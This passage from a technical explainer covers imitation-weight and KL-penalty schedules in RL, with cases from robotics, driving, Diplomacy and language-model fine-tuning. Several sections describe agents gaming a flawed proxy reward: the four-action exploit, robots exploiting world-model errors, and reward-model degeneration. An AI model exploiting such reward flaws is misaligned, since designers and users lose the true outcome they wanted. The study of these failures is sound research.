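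$$\sum_{(s,a)\sim\pi} A(s,a)\,\nabla \ln \pi(a\mid s) \;+\; \lambda_0\lambda_1^k A_{\max} \sum_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}} \nabla \ln \pi(a\mid s).$$

The first sum covers the agent's own actions and the second covers the demonstrated ones. $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage among the agent's recent actions, so the weight on the demonstrations scales with the reward. Because $\lambda_1$ is below 1, their influence fades. With $\lambda_1 = 0.95$, for example, the factor $\lambda_1^k$ halves about every 14 rounds.

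### Fixed, decaying and two-stage weights

An engineer can keep the cloning weight $\beta$ fixed, reduce it gradually, or switch from a high value to a low one:

$$\beta_t = \beta_0, \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0 e^{-kt}, \qquad \beta_t = \begin{cases}\beta_{\text{high}} & t < T_s\\ \beta_{\text{low}} & t \ge T_s.\end{cases}$$

In the four-action example, suppose the agent maximises its proxy return plus $\beta$ times the average log-probability of the demonstrator's actions, as in the driving method of Lu and colleagues. The best policy for each value of $\beta$ is then as follows.

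| Weight $\beta$ | Probability of D | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02% | 1.56 | 1.55 |
| 10 | 0.06% | 1.62 | 1.58 |
| 8 | 4.6% | 2.02 | −0.74 |
| 5 | 40% | 5.00 | −19 |
| 1 | 88% | 9.00 | −44 |

A fixed weight of 10 or more keeps the agent close to the demonstrator, but no fixed weight raises the true return above about 1.6, far below the 3 it would get by always picking B. Below a weight of about 8.4, the agent quickly shifts to picking mostly D. If the weight starts at 20 and falls by 5% per round, it drops below that threshold after 17 rounds. The proxy return rises throughout, so this shift can't be detected from the training curve.

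A falling weight is an advantage when the reward is accurate. All three schedules can protect the agent early in training, when its value estimates are poor, so the choice between them depends mostly on how much the engineer trusts the reward.

Qin and Zhao (2026), in *Fuzzy Explainable Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation*, compared schedules for the cloning weight on a simulated robot that learned to drive through four increasingly cluttered environments in turn. Their two-stage schedule used a strong weight for the first 20% of training episodes and 0.01 after that. (The paper gives the strong weight as 10 in one place and 1 in another.) In the alternatives, the weight decayed exponentially or followed a smooth S-shaped decline.

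| Schedule | Average success on all four environments after training |
|---|---|
| Two-stage | 93% |
| Exponential decay | 91% |
| S-shaped decline | 88% |

In the second environment, the two-stage robot did worse for a while after the switch, then recovered. Qin and Zhao attribute both the dip and the better final result to the longer period of free exploration. They expect that suitable settings could make the schedules perform about equally, and the best two differ by only two points. The success rate counts both collisions and timeouts as failures, so these results do not show which schedule was safest.

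In a separate test in a narrow corridor, the robot failed without cloning. It had similar success rates with a fixed weight and with the two-stage schedule. With the fixed weight, however, it kept the strong preference for caution it had copied from the demonstrations, while with the two-stage schedule it learned to favour efficient movement, which suited the corridor better.

Switching also carries a risk because the robot mostly follows good paths under strong cloning, so the critic is trained on few failures and may overestimate the value of actions it has no data on. When Qin and Zhao used an ordinary neural network as the critic, the success rate began to fall about 40 episodes after the switch and eventually collapsed. They avoided this with a critic made of 600 local rules, which start with low values and change mainly when the robot encounters the situations they cover.

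### Setting the weight from the robot's own results

The weight can also depend on the situation instead of on time. Sun and Song train a robot this way in their method DICE-RL. They first clone demonstrations, then freeze the cloned policy and train a small network that adds a correction $c$ to its actions. The objective resembles that of TD3+BC:

$$\min_c\; \mathbb{E}\left[-Q(s, a_{\text{clone}} + c) + \beta \lVert c\rVert^2\right].$$

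They remove the penalty on a correction when the critic rates the corrected action at least as highly as the original and the critic's estimate is somewhat below the return the robot has obtained from that state. The second condition stops a critic that overestimates returns from switching off the penalty by itself. This filter helped on most tasks, especially the two longest.

If the critic's estimate rises steadily with slope $g$, the best correction is $g/2\beta$, so doubling the weight halves the correction. Sun and Song tried weights of 50, 100 and 150 on four simulated tasks:

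- On two short tasks, picking up a can and placing a square nut, 50 worked best. They think higher weights prevented corrections that the robot needed.
- On a task with two robot arms, the three weights gave similar results.
- On Tool Hang, a long and precise assembly task, 100 worked best. Sun and Song suggest that the useful corrections there are small, so the penalty costs them little while it prevents the policy from drifting.

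On Tool Hang, the method raised success from 45% to over 90% within about 2,000 practice episodes, starting from 50 demonstrations. Two other methods that also learn corrections, but without a comparable penalty, did well on the short tasks, but their performance collapsed on the long ones. The methods also differ in other ways, so the penalty may not explain the whole gap.

In DICE-RL, short for Distribution Contractive RL, the cloned policy proposes a range of actions, and training with reward contracts that range towards the actions that succeed. The cloned policy with the best initial score is therefore not always the best starting point. On the two-arm task, a policy cloned from several people started out better than one cloned from skilled operators, but improved less because its failures were more varied and so harder to correct. Policies taken partway through cloning also improved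 more than those cloned for longer, because they still proposed more good alternatives.

### Protecting a robot from errors in a simulated world

In *Dream to Remember*, Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues (2026) trained robots in a learned world model, a network that predicts what the robot will see after each action. They froze a cloned policy that turns random noise into actions, then trained a small network to choose noise that produces better actions. A classifier checks each predicted state and gives a reward if the task appears complete.

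Both the world model and the classifier can be wrong, so the steering network may learn to exploit their errors. To prevent this, Tharwat and colleagues penalise the squared distance between the steered action and the action the frozen policy would have produced from random noise. They compared penalty weights of 0.005 and 0.05 on a task in which the robot turns off a lightbulb. With the smaller weight, the robot learned shortcuts that worked in the world model but did poorly in the test environment. With the larger weight, it learned faster and reached a higher final success rate. They expect that a still larger weight would keep the robot from improving beyond its starting skill, but they don't report testing one.

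Across eight such tasks, training on each one separately raised average success from 64% to 80%. When Tharwat and colleagues trained in the test environment itself, they set the cloning weight to zero, arguing that a real reward leaves nothing to exploit. This is reasonable only if the success signal captures what the designer wants.

They used another penalty to protect skills the robot was not currently practising. The world model generates imagined runs of earlier tasks, and a KL penalty keeps the steering network close to its earlier behaviour in those runs. In a sequence of eight new tasks in varied scenes, final average success was 75% with this penalty and 17% without it. A version that applied the penalty to images from the current task, paired with instructions for other tasks, reached only 25%. As with DQfD, the penalty protected behaviour mainly in the states where it was applied.

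### When most of the gain comes from the starting point

A lasting penalty sometimes adds little beyond a good start. In *CADET*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained a program to route printed circuit boards, which means connecting components with copper tracks without breaking spacing and other design rules. Few recordings of engineers doing this are public, so they used a generator that builds each board one connection point at a time, keeping a point only if it can find a valid route to it. This produced 100,000 boards, each with a complete demonstration.

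Song and colleagues first trained a policy to imitate the demonstrations, then trained it on reward, with a KL penalty of weight 0.05 for diverging from the imitation policy. The reward favours complete circuit boards that follow the design rules, and penalises vias, the plated holes that connect copper layers. They tested the approach on 141 real boards.

| Training | Boards routed without errors | Vias per board |
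|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 43.1% | 11.9 |
| Reward only | 38.0% | 4.8 |
| Cloning, then reward with the KL penalty | 67.2% | 10.4 |
| Cloning, then reward without the KL penalty | between 63.3% and 66.5% | 7.7 |

Most of the improvement came from starting with the clone. The KL penalty added at most about four percentage points and preserved some of the clone's heavy use of vias. Song and colleagues attribute that heavy use to the demonstrations, all of which end in a fully routed board. A policy trained on them keeps working on a difficult connection when it might do better to move on.

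Cloning does not train a critic, so when they switched to reward, they froze the policy for the first 10 to 50 rounds while the critic learned to predict returns.

### When reward training destroys a good imitator

Dimitrov and Spigler (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL*, found that further training on reward ruined an imitator that already worked. They simulated a tumour in which drug-sensitive and drug-resistant cells compete for room. The drug kills only the sensitive cells, and killing them too early lets the resistant ones spread. Toxicity also builds up with each dose. A cure requires 200 consecutive days with the tumour below 5% of its maximum sustainable size and with resistant cells in the minority.

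The demonstrator was a hand-tuned program based on optimal control. It waited until competition had reduced the resistant cells, gave the maximum dose to shrink the tumour, then held the dose at 0.25. Dimitrov and Spigler trained a policy to imitate 500 of its treatments, and the policy cured all 30 test cases.

They then trained the clone with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a common actor–critic method that also rewards randomness. The cure rate fell from 100% to 0% within 1,000 updates. Neither changing the reward for randomness nor switching to TD3 helped. A fixed penalty for departing from the clone also failed at every weight they tried (0.1, 1 and 10). SAC without demonstrations never found a cure.

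The retrained policy gave low doses from the start and held the tumour at about 30% of its maximum size. This failure was obvious only because Dimitrov and Spigler knew that a cure was possible. Someone comparing the policy with ordinary treatment rules could have seen the stable tumour as a success.

They blame the critic, which gave the retrained policy's dose a higher estimate than the demonstrator's at 96% of the states along the demonstrator's successful treatment. They acknowledge that this fits their explanation without proving it. An action value assumes that the agent follows its current policy afterwards, and this policy never cures anyone, so one correct dose followed by many wrong ones may really be worth little. The measurement therefore helps explain why the policy did not recover, but is less useful for explaining why it collapsed.

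The collapse may have begun with an untrained critic. Cloning had trained only the policy, and none of the remedies let the critic learn before the policy began to change, a step that Song and colleagues included. The penalty may also have been too weak. At a weight of 10, it was about as large as the reward for a single step, while the critic's estimates add up rewards over hundreds of days. The study covers one tumour model with one set of parameters, so it does not show that reward training generally harms good imitators.

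Reward training also couldn't have raised this clone's cure rate, which was already 100%. But when Dimitrov and Spigler added small random errors to the clone's measurements, its cure rate fell to 5%, while the demonstrator still cured every case. Running DAgger with noisy measurements might fix this without reward training.

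## Driving and negotiating among people

An agent that drives or negotiates among people has a second reason to act as they do: they need to predict its next move, and they usually do so by assuming that it follows their own conventions. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) give the example of a four-way stop, where a self-driving car should follow the human convention even if it could find a different solution that works just as well among copies of itself.

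Reward alone often does not determine which convention an agent should follow. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road, and each earns 1 if both keep right or both keep left, and 0 otherwise. Designers often train such agents by self-play, in which copies of one policy interact with each other. The copies earn 1 whether they all keep left or all keep right. But a car that keeps left among people who keep right 99% of the time earns only 0.01 on average.

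An imitation penalty can break the tie. KL(policy ‖ human), the KL divergence from human behaviour, is 4.6 nats for always keeping left and 0.01 nats for always keeping right. With a penalty weight of 0.01, keeping left scores 0.954 and keeping right scores 0.9999. The penalty has to act early, because once all the copies keep left, a car that switches to the right loses 1 in reward and reduces its penalty by less than 0.05, so training can get stuck. At the start, when the copies choose sides at random, both sides earn the same reward, so even a small penalty decides between them.

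The reference policy also has to be learned from the people the agent will meet. A car trained on recordings from San Francisco would drive on the wrong side of the road in London.

### Adding a safety reward to recorded driving

BC-SAC, the driving method of Lu and colleagues at Waymo, adds behaviour cloning to SAC, the algorithm that ruined the cloned tumour treatment. The critic learns from reward in the usual way, and the actor maximises

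$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi}\bigl[Q(s,a) + \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s))\bigr] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\bigl[\log\pi(a\mid s)\bigr].$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the policy's entropy, which SAC normally rewards to encourage randomness. The cloning term and the reward both guide the car in familiar situations, but in situations unlike any recording, the cloning term provides little guidance and the policy depends mainly on the reward.

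The reward covers only safety. If $d$ is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, and $e$ is how far the car is inside the edge of the road, it is

$$R = \min(d-1,\,0) + \max\bigl(-2,\ \min(e-1,\,0)\bigr).$$

A car that passes 0.4 metres from a parked van while 0.7 metres inside the road edge gets a reward of −0.6 − 0.3 = −0.9. The highest possible reward is zero, which a car can earn by standing still in an empty lane. The car has to learn everything else about driving, including moving forward at all, from the demonstrations.

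Lu and colleagues used more than 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco, split into ten-second segments. They ranked the segments by difficulty, using a classifier that predicts whether one of Waymo's planning programs would crash or nearly crash in each one. The results below are for policies trained on the hardest tenth of the data. A failure is any collision or departure from the road, and the last column compares the distance the policy covered with the distance the human driver covered.

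| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, all segments | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 97% |
| SAC (reward only) | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 88% |

MGAIL is a version of GAIL that also uses a model of how the car moves. On the hardest 1% of segments, BC-SAC had 38% fewer failures than MGAIL, which is the paper's headline figure, and 55% fewer than plain cloning. Over all segments, MGAIL failed slightly less often than BC-SAC and covered more distance, so the evidence for adding reward comes from the hard scenes.

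Imitation does worst in those scenes partly because the recordings contain few of them. When Lu and colleagues trained the cloned policy on the hardest tenth of the data instead of all of it, its failure rate in the hardest scenes fell from 9.7% to 5.8%. Imitation also has no separate penalty for a collision. A car that passes a pedestrian with 10 centimetres too little clearance may match the demonstration almost exactly and still cause an injury. In a sample of 40 failures from each method, MGAIL clipped an object 16 times and left the road 8 times, while BC-SAC clipped an object 8 times and left the road twice.

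Hard scenes can also call for abrupt changes in behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving* (Cao, Bıyık and colleagues, 2020) describes a car turning left while a truck hides an oncoming vehicle. The car can go if the oncoming vehicle slows down, but must stop if that vehicle is slightly faster. A network whose output changes smoothly between similar situations may do something in between, such as creeping into the junction. Cao and colleagues cloned an aggressive and a timid driving style separately, then used reinforcement learning to switch between them. In simulation, this was safer and more efficient than using either style throughout.

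Lu and colleagues also varied the imitation weight, using a smaller sample of the hard segments. Balancing imitation and reward gave the best results. With reward alone, the car swerved and accelerated abruptly, and in one scene it slowed down in a junction and was hit from behind. Adding a small reward for progress made the combined policy cover more ground with little loss of safety, but a large one made the policy worse.

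The simulator complicates these comparisons because the other road users replay their recorded movements and cannot react. In the sample of failures, other vehicles ran into the BC-SAC car 15 times after it left the recorded path, compared with 6 times for MGAIL. Real drivers might have braked, but such collisions could also happen if people could not predict what the car would do. Tests with replayed traffic cannot distinguish between these explanations.

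### When the demonstrator is bad at the task

Behaving like people is less useful when they perform badly and nobody nearby needs to predict what the agent will do. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (Lee and Kong, 2025) studies a simulated car whose rear tyres suddenly lose grip on a slippery road. The driver has to stop the spin and avoid up to two obstacles placed 30 to 70 metres ahead. A person using a racing-game steering wheel recorded 200 attempts, about 21 minutes of driving. The same person succeeded in about 15% of tests on unfamiliar layouts.

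| Method | Success in 500 test runs |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.4% |
| Adversarial imitation plus task reward | 8.6% |
| SAC (reward only) | 19.0% |
| BC-SAC | 34.6% |
| QC-SAC | 81.8% |

Cloning and adversarial imitation both performed worse than training on reward alone. The adversarial method adds a classifier's score for resembling the demonstrations to the task reward, so its critic learns to assign higher values to bad driving. BC-SAC leaves the critic's reward unchanged and adds imitation only to the actor. BC-SAC's result suggests that even these demonstrations contained useful information.

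The remaining problem is a direct conflict between the objectives. If the demonstrator turned the wheel the wrong way, the cloning term makes that action more likely while the value term makes it less likely. QC-SAC, Lee and Kong's own method, avoids this by weighting each demonstrated action by

$$C = \max\bigl(Q(s,a_E) - Q(s,a_\pi),\ 0\bigr),$$

where $a_E$ is the demonstrator's action and $a_\pi$ is the policy's. If the critic values them at 12 and 10, the weight is 2. If the demonstrator's action is worth only 7, the weight is zero and the agent ignores it. QC-SAC also trains the critic on the demonstrations, and adds the agent's own episodes to them when they earn more than the average. Of its 91 failures, Lee and Kong judged that 87 were physically unavoidable.

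This filter relies entirely on the reward. In the four-action example, an agent that has discovered D values it at 10 and the demonstrated B at 3, so the filter would switch off imitation when the agent needed it. The filter suits skid control, where success is easy to define and nobody has to predict what the car will do.

### Self-play with a little human data

Self-play gives an agent far more practice than recordings can, but the agent adapts to partners that are copies of itself. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, point out that cars trained this way may drive closer together than human comfort and reaction times allow.

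They trained simulated cars with a reward of 1 for reaching a destination and nothing else. A car that crashed or left the road was removed from the scene, so it could no longer earn the reward. The training loss was

$$(1-\beta)\,L_{\text{PPO}} + \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{reference}\,\|\,\text{policy}),$$

with $\beta = 0.06$. $L_{\text{PPO}}$ is the loss of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The reference was a policy cloned from 30 minutes of human driving. The penalty covers the states that the learning agent visits, so it applies even where the recordings have no data, although the reference may be a poor guide there.

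Cornelisse and Vinitsky then put one trained car among replayed human drivers in 10,000 unseen scenes. It collided in 14.7% of scenes when trained with the penalty and 27.3% without it. The cloned policy collided in 14.4% but reached its destination only 44% of the time, compared with 76% for the penalised policy. On the training scenes, the penalty reduced the average distance from the human drivers' paths from 1.32 to 0.54, but the share of destinations reached fell by about one percentage point.

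These collision rates are far too high for real traffic, and Cornelisse and Vinitsky note that the policies were still improving when training ended. Later work used much faster simulators. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems from 2025. GIGAFLOW used no human demonstrations, but its designers had to tune nine reward terms to make it drive naturally. SPACeR penalised departures from a large imitation model trained on the whole Waymo dataset of 500,000 scenes.

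Cornelisse and colleagues tested how little human data would be enough. Their cars were trained for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, with a reward of 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. The table gives results for one trained car among road users replayed from recordings, in 10,000 held-out scenes. At-fault collisions exclude cases such as a replayed car hitting the trained car from behind. Realism is a score from a Waymo benchmark that measures how closely simulated driving resembles the recordings.

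| Training | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 0.680 |
| Self-play with a KL penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.725 |
| SMART (imitation) | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.755 |

The imitator had the highest realism score but more than twice as many at-fault collisions as the penalised agent. A high score for resembling people is therefore weak evidence of safety. More human data had little effect on the penalised agent. Its at-fault collision rate was 0.6% with three hours of data and 0.8% with 30 hours, and its realism did not improve.

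With or without the penalty, the self-play agent completed about 97% of scenes without a collision or leaving the road. The penalty did make its failures less dangerous. The share of at-fault collisions that involved a change in speed above 15 miles per hour, where the risk of serious injury rises substantially, fell from 23% to 2%.

Part of the explanation is that the penalised cars drove more slowly. Discounting encourages the agent to hurry even without an explicit reward for speed. Trips averaged 38 steps with self-play alone and 64 with the penalty. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.68 after 38 steps and 0.53 after 64. The penalised cars therefore earned less discounted reward for finishing a trip, but drove at a more human pace. They also left larger gaps and yielded at junctions.

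The saving in data is smaller than "30 minutes" suggests, because the simulator took its maps, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenes. The tests also used replayed drivers, which are easy to exploit. Agents trained against the replays had at-fault collision rates of only 0.2% to 0.3% when tested with them, but 0.8% to 1.2% when tested with copies of themselves. The penalised self-play agents' at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8% in the 200 hardest interactive scenes. None of these experiments tested a trained agent in a real car on a road with people.

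### Diplomacy and the cost of unhuman moves

Researchers have tested the same idea against people in the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for territory in Europe through what *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) calls "a mix of teamwork and betrayal". Players reveal their orders simultaneously, and one player's army can support another's. In the no-press version they cannot exchange messages, so they must signal their intentions through moves.

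Self-play works without human data in chess and Go because one player's gain is the other's loss. In such games it can find a strategy that does not lose on average against any opponent. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that this guarantee disappears when players need to cooperate. It compares the problem to language, since agents that learned to communicate through self-play would almost certainly not end up speaking English. DORA, an earlier agent trained only by self-play, was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy but played the seven-player game badly with anyone except copies of itself.

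Starting from a human imitator does not solve this. Paquette and colleagues trained one on more than 150,000 human games and then trained it further by self-play. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, the resulting agent was stronger among other self-play agents but weaker among agents that imitated people.

The piKL method of Jacob and colleagues instead charges for unhuman moves whenever the agent plans. Each player's objective is

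$$u(\pi) - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau),$$

where $u$ is the expected score and $\tau$ is a policy cloned from human games. Before each turn, the program does the following:

1. Use the cloned policy to list up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player.
2. Simulate all seven players choosing from these lists, and estimate the outcome with a network trained on human games.
3. Update $Q(a)$, the average score of each choice $a$ against what the others have chosen so far.
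4. Choose again, with probabilities that approach $\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\beta}$ as the rounds continue.

After many rounds, the agent plays according to its average policy.

Suppose people choose a familiar move 90% of the time and an unusual one 10% of the time, and the unusual move is worth 0.05 more on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula gives the unusual move a probability of 15% when $\beta = 0.1$, 94% when $\beta = 0.01$, and almost 100% when $\beta = 0.001$.

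With a penalty weight of 0.1, piKL predicted human moves about as well as the cloned policy and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of that policy. At 0.001, it scored higher and predicted human moves better than search without a penalty. Staying somewhat close to human play therefore made the agent stronger, at least against opponents who played like people. In chess and Go, a related form of search predicted human moves better than cloning alone, probably because strong players also plan ahead.

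Bakhtin and colleagues built piKL into self-play training to create the agent Diplodocus. It models a mixture of players, with penalty weights from 0.0001 to 0.1, but after the opening turn it uses 0.0001 for its own moves. At that weight, the penalty for a departure of 4.6 nats is less than 0.0005 of the score. Diplodocus is therefore almost free to choose the strongest move on its list, while still predicting that other players will behave like people.

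Two versions of Diplodocus and two other agents played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, and nobody knew which player was the agent. An average player would score about 14%. The ranking below uses Elo, a rating that accounts for the strength of opponents, and covers the 43 participants with at least five games.

| Agent | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
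| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The High version had modelled more human-like players during training. BRBot had learned the best response to the cloned policy, so its result suggests that much of the gain comes from predicting people well. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the error margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best human players. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much clearer. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and all three said they would most like to cooperate with a version of Diplodocus.

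An agent can be a good partner in this sense without being trustworthy, because the penalty keeps it close to human play, which in Diplomacy includes betraying allies.

Meta's Cicero, published in 2022, extended the approach to the full game, in which players negotiate by private message. It used piKL to predict the other players' moves and plan its own, and a language model to write messages that fitted the plan. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

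## The KL penalty and how to set its weight

The Diplomacy programs built on piKL multiply an imitator's probability for each move by $e^{Q/\beta}$ and rescale the results. The same rule gives the best policy for any agent that maximises reward minus a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, where the policy is the first argument of the KL divergence. At least in small cases, we can therefore calculate the effect of a given weight before training.

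### The best policy for a given weight

Let $\rho(a)$ be the reference policy's probability of action $a$, and $r(a)$ the reward. The agent chooses $\pi$ to maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) \;-\; \beta \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}.$$

Since $r(a) = \beta \ln e^{r(a)/\beta}$, the two sums combine into one:

$$-\beta \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}.$$

The quantities under the fraction bar do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing them by their total, $Z = \sum_a \rho(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$, gives a proper policy:

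$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\rho(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

The objective then equals $\beta\ln Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The best policy is $\pi^*$, because $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$ and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

For any two actions, the formula gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\rho(a)}{\rho(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}.$$

If one action's reward exceeds another's by $\beta$, the odds of choosing it over the other are 2.7 times those under the reference policy. A difference of $2.3\beta$ multiplies the odds by 10. Actions with equal rewards keep their reference proportions. The policy depends only on the ratio of reward to $\beta$, which *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) makes explicit by dividing the whole objective by the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward therefore has the same effect on the policy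 as halving $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ is hard to interpret without the reward scale.

If the reference never takes an action, $\rho(a)$ is zero and so is $\pi^*(a)$, however high the reward, because any policy that took the action would have an infinite penalty. If the reference takes the action with even a small probability $p$, the penalty for always taking it is finite, at $\beta\ln(1/p)$. That is $9.2\beta$ for one chance in 10,000 and $13.8\beta$ for one in a million, so making the action a hundred times rarer adds only $4.6\beta$. Neural networks usually give every action at least a tiny probability, so in practice a high enough reward can overcome the penalty for almost any action.

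This derivation treats behaviour as a single choice. A language model's whole reply can count as one choice, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole sequences of steps. If outcomes also depend on chance, the agent can change the probabilities of its own actions but not those of random events. The formula then uses the action value, minus the expected future penalties, in place of the reward.

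### Reading the formula as Bayesian updating

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that this formula has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the strength of the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. In the four-action example with $\beta = 2$, the prior odds of D against A are 1 to 6,000. D's proxy reward is 9 higher than A's, so the evidence multiplies these odds by $e^{4.5}$, or about 90, and the posterior odds are about 1 to 67.

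The update can also be carried out literally, with an inspector who approves or rejects each action the demonstrator proposes. Subtracting 10 from every reward leaves the best policy unchanged and lets us treat $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that the inspector approves the action. The inspector always approves D, and approves B 3% of the time, A 1.1% and C 0.7%. If the demonstrator keeps proposing actions until one is approved, which takes about 61 proposals on average, the approved actions follow $\pi^*$ exactly. Training with a KL penalty is meant to produce the same behaviour without the rejected proposals.

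The weight $\beta$ sets how much an approval counts as evidence. When $\beta$ is large, the inspector approves all actions at similar rates, so an approval leads to only a small update. When $\beta$ is small, the agent treats the reward as close to "absolute truth", in the words of *Conditioning Predictive Models*.

Korbak and colleagues use this reading to justify the penalty. Without the penalty, the best policy for a language model would be to produce only the highest-scoring text. They argue that this would be a mistake even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because a language model should keep a range of outputs. That is debatable, since people sometimes want the same answer every time, such as the shortest route through a maze, and those who want variety could include it in the reward. The case for the penalty is stronger when the reward is unreliable, because it then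 makes sense to give some weight to the prior.

Korbak and colleagues' interpretation also separates choosing a target policy from reaching it. If the target $\pi^*$ is harmful, a better training algorithm will only reach it more reliably. But the interpretation gives little help in choosing $\beta$, as they acknowledge. The right weight would be 1 if rewards were log-probabilities of approval, but most reward scores are not.

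### The four-action example at different weights

The table applies the formula to the four-action example, where B is the best action and D is the exploit.

| Weight $\beta$ | Probability of B | Probability of D | Proxy return | True return | KL from demonstrator (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact imitation | 30% | 0.01% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 42% | 0.08% | 1.78 | 1.74 | 0.036 |
| 2.5 | 50% | 0.27% | 1.97 | 1.81 | 0.098 |
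| 2 | 55% | 0.61% | 2.11 | 1.75 | 0.16 |
| 1.5 | 62% | 2.2% | 2.41 | 1.09 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 61% | 22% | 4.19 | −9.1 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 99.7% | 9.98 | −49.9 | 9.2 |

(These weights are not comparable with the earlier ones for this example, which multiplied the average log-probability of the demonstrator's actions.)

The true return peaks at a weight of about 2.5 and is worse than the demonstrator's below about 1.7, so reducing the best weight by a third wipes out the whole gain over the demonstrator. The proxy return keeps rising as the weight falls. The true return deteriorates quickly because the reward appears in an exponent. Halving $\beta$ from 2 to 1 multiplies the term for B by 4.5 and the term for D by 148.

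Too large a weight does much less damage than too small a one. At $\beta = 10$, four times the best value, the true return is still 1.60. An engineer who doubts the reward should therefore choose a larger weight. The agent will then improve less, and here even the best weight achieves only about a fifth of the possible improvement from 1.50 to 3.

The best weight also depends on how often the demonstrator takes the exploit. If the demonstrator took D with probability one in a million, a weight of 1 would give a true return of 2.39 instead of −9.1. If the demonstrator never took D, the true return would approach 3 as $\beta$ approached 0. In a real task, nobody knows all the exploits or how often the demonstrator takes each one.

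### How language-model developers compute the penalty

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, and the number of possible replies is far too large to sum over. Developers instead estimate the KL divergence from the replies the model produces in training:

1. Sample a reply from the model being trained.
2. Record the log-probability that this model gave to each token.
3. Run the frozen reference model on the same text and record its log-probabilities.
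4. Subtract the reference's log-probabilities from the model's and add up the differences.

Suppose the trained model gave the three tokens of a reply probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, and the reference gave them 0.25, 0.4 and 0.6. The differences in log probability add up to $\ln 2 + 0 + \ln 1.5$, or about 1.1 nats. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty for this reply is 0.11. The total can be negative for a single reply if the reference gave it a higher probability than the trained model did, but its average over the trained model's own replies is the KL divergence, which cannot be negative. Some developers subtract the penalty from the reward, and others add a separate KL term to the training loss. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) works through both methods.

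Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) made early and influential use of this penalty in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They trained GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. People picked the best of four continuations, and a second network, the reward model, learned from their choices to predict which text they would prefer. The reward was this model's score, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the original model's text, which gives the penalty weight a stable meaning.

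"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" used a KL penalty to keep the text varied and within the range where the reward model was reliable. The human raters judged only style, so the task also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without the penalty, in a test where a sentiment classifier supplied the reward, the model wrote "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Replacing the penalty with a bonus for randomness also produced nonsense.

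The formula for $\pi^*$ describes the end point of successful training, which a real run may not reach. In the same sentiment test, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best possible reward at each KL divergence by reweighting samples from the original model. After two million training episodes, their policy's reward was still well below the estimate for its KL divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap.

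### A fixed weight or a fixed budget

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same weight but different random seeds could end at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust the weight. If $d$ is the measured KL divergence and $d^*$ is the target, the controller multiplies $\beta$ at each update by

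$$1 + 0.1\left(\frac{d}{d^*} - 1\right).$$

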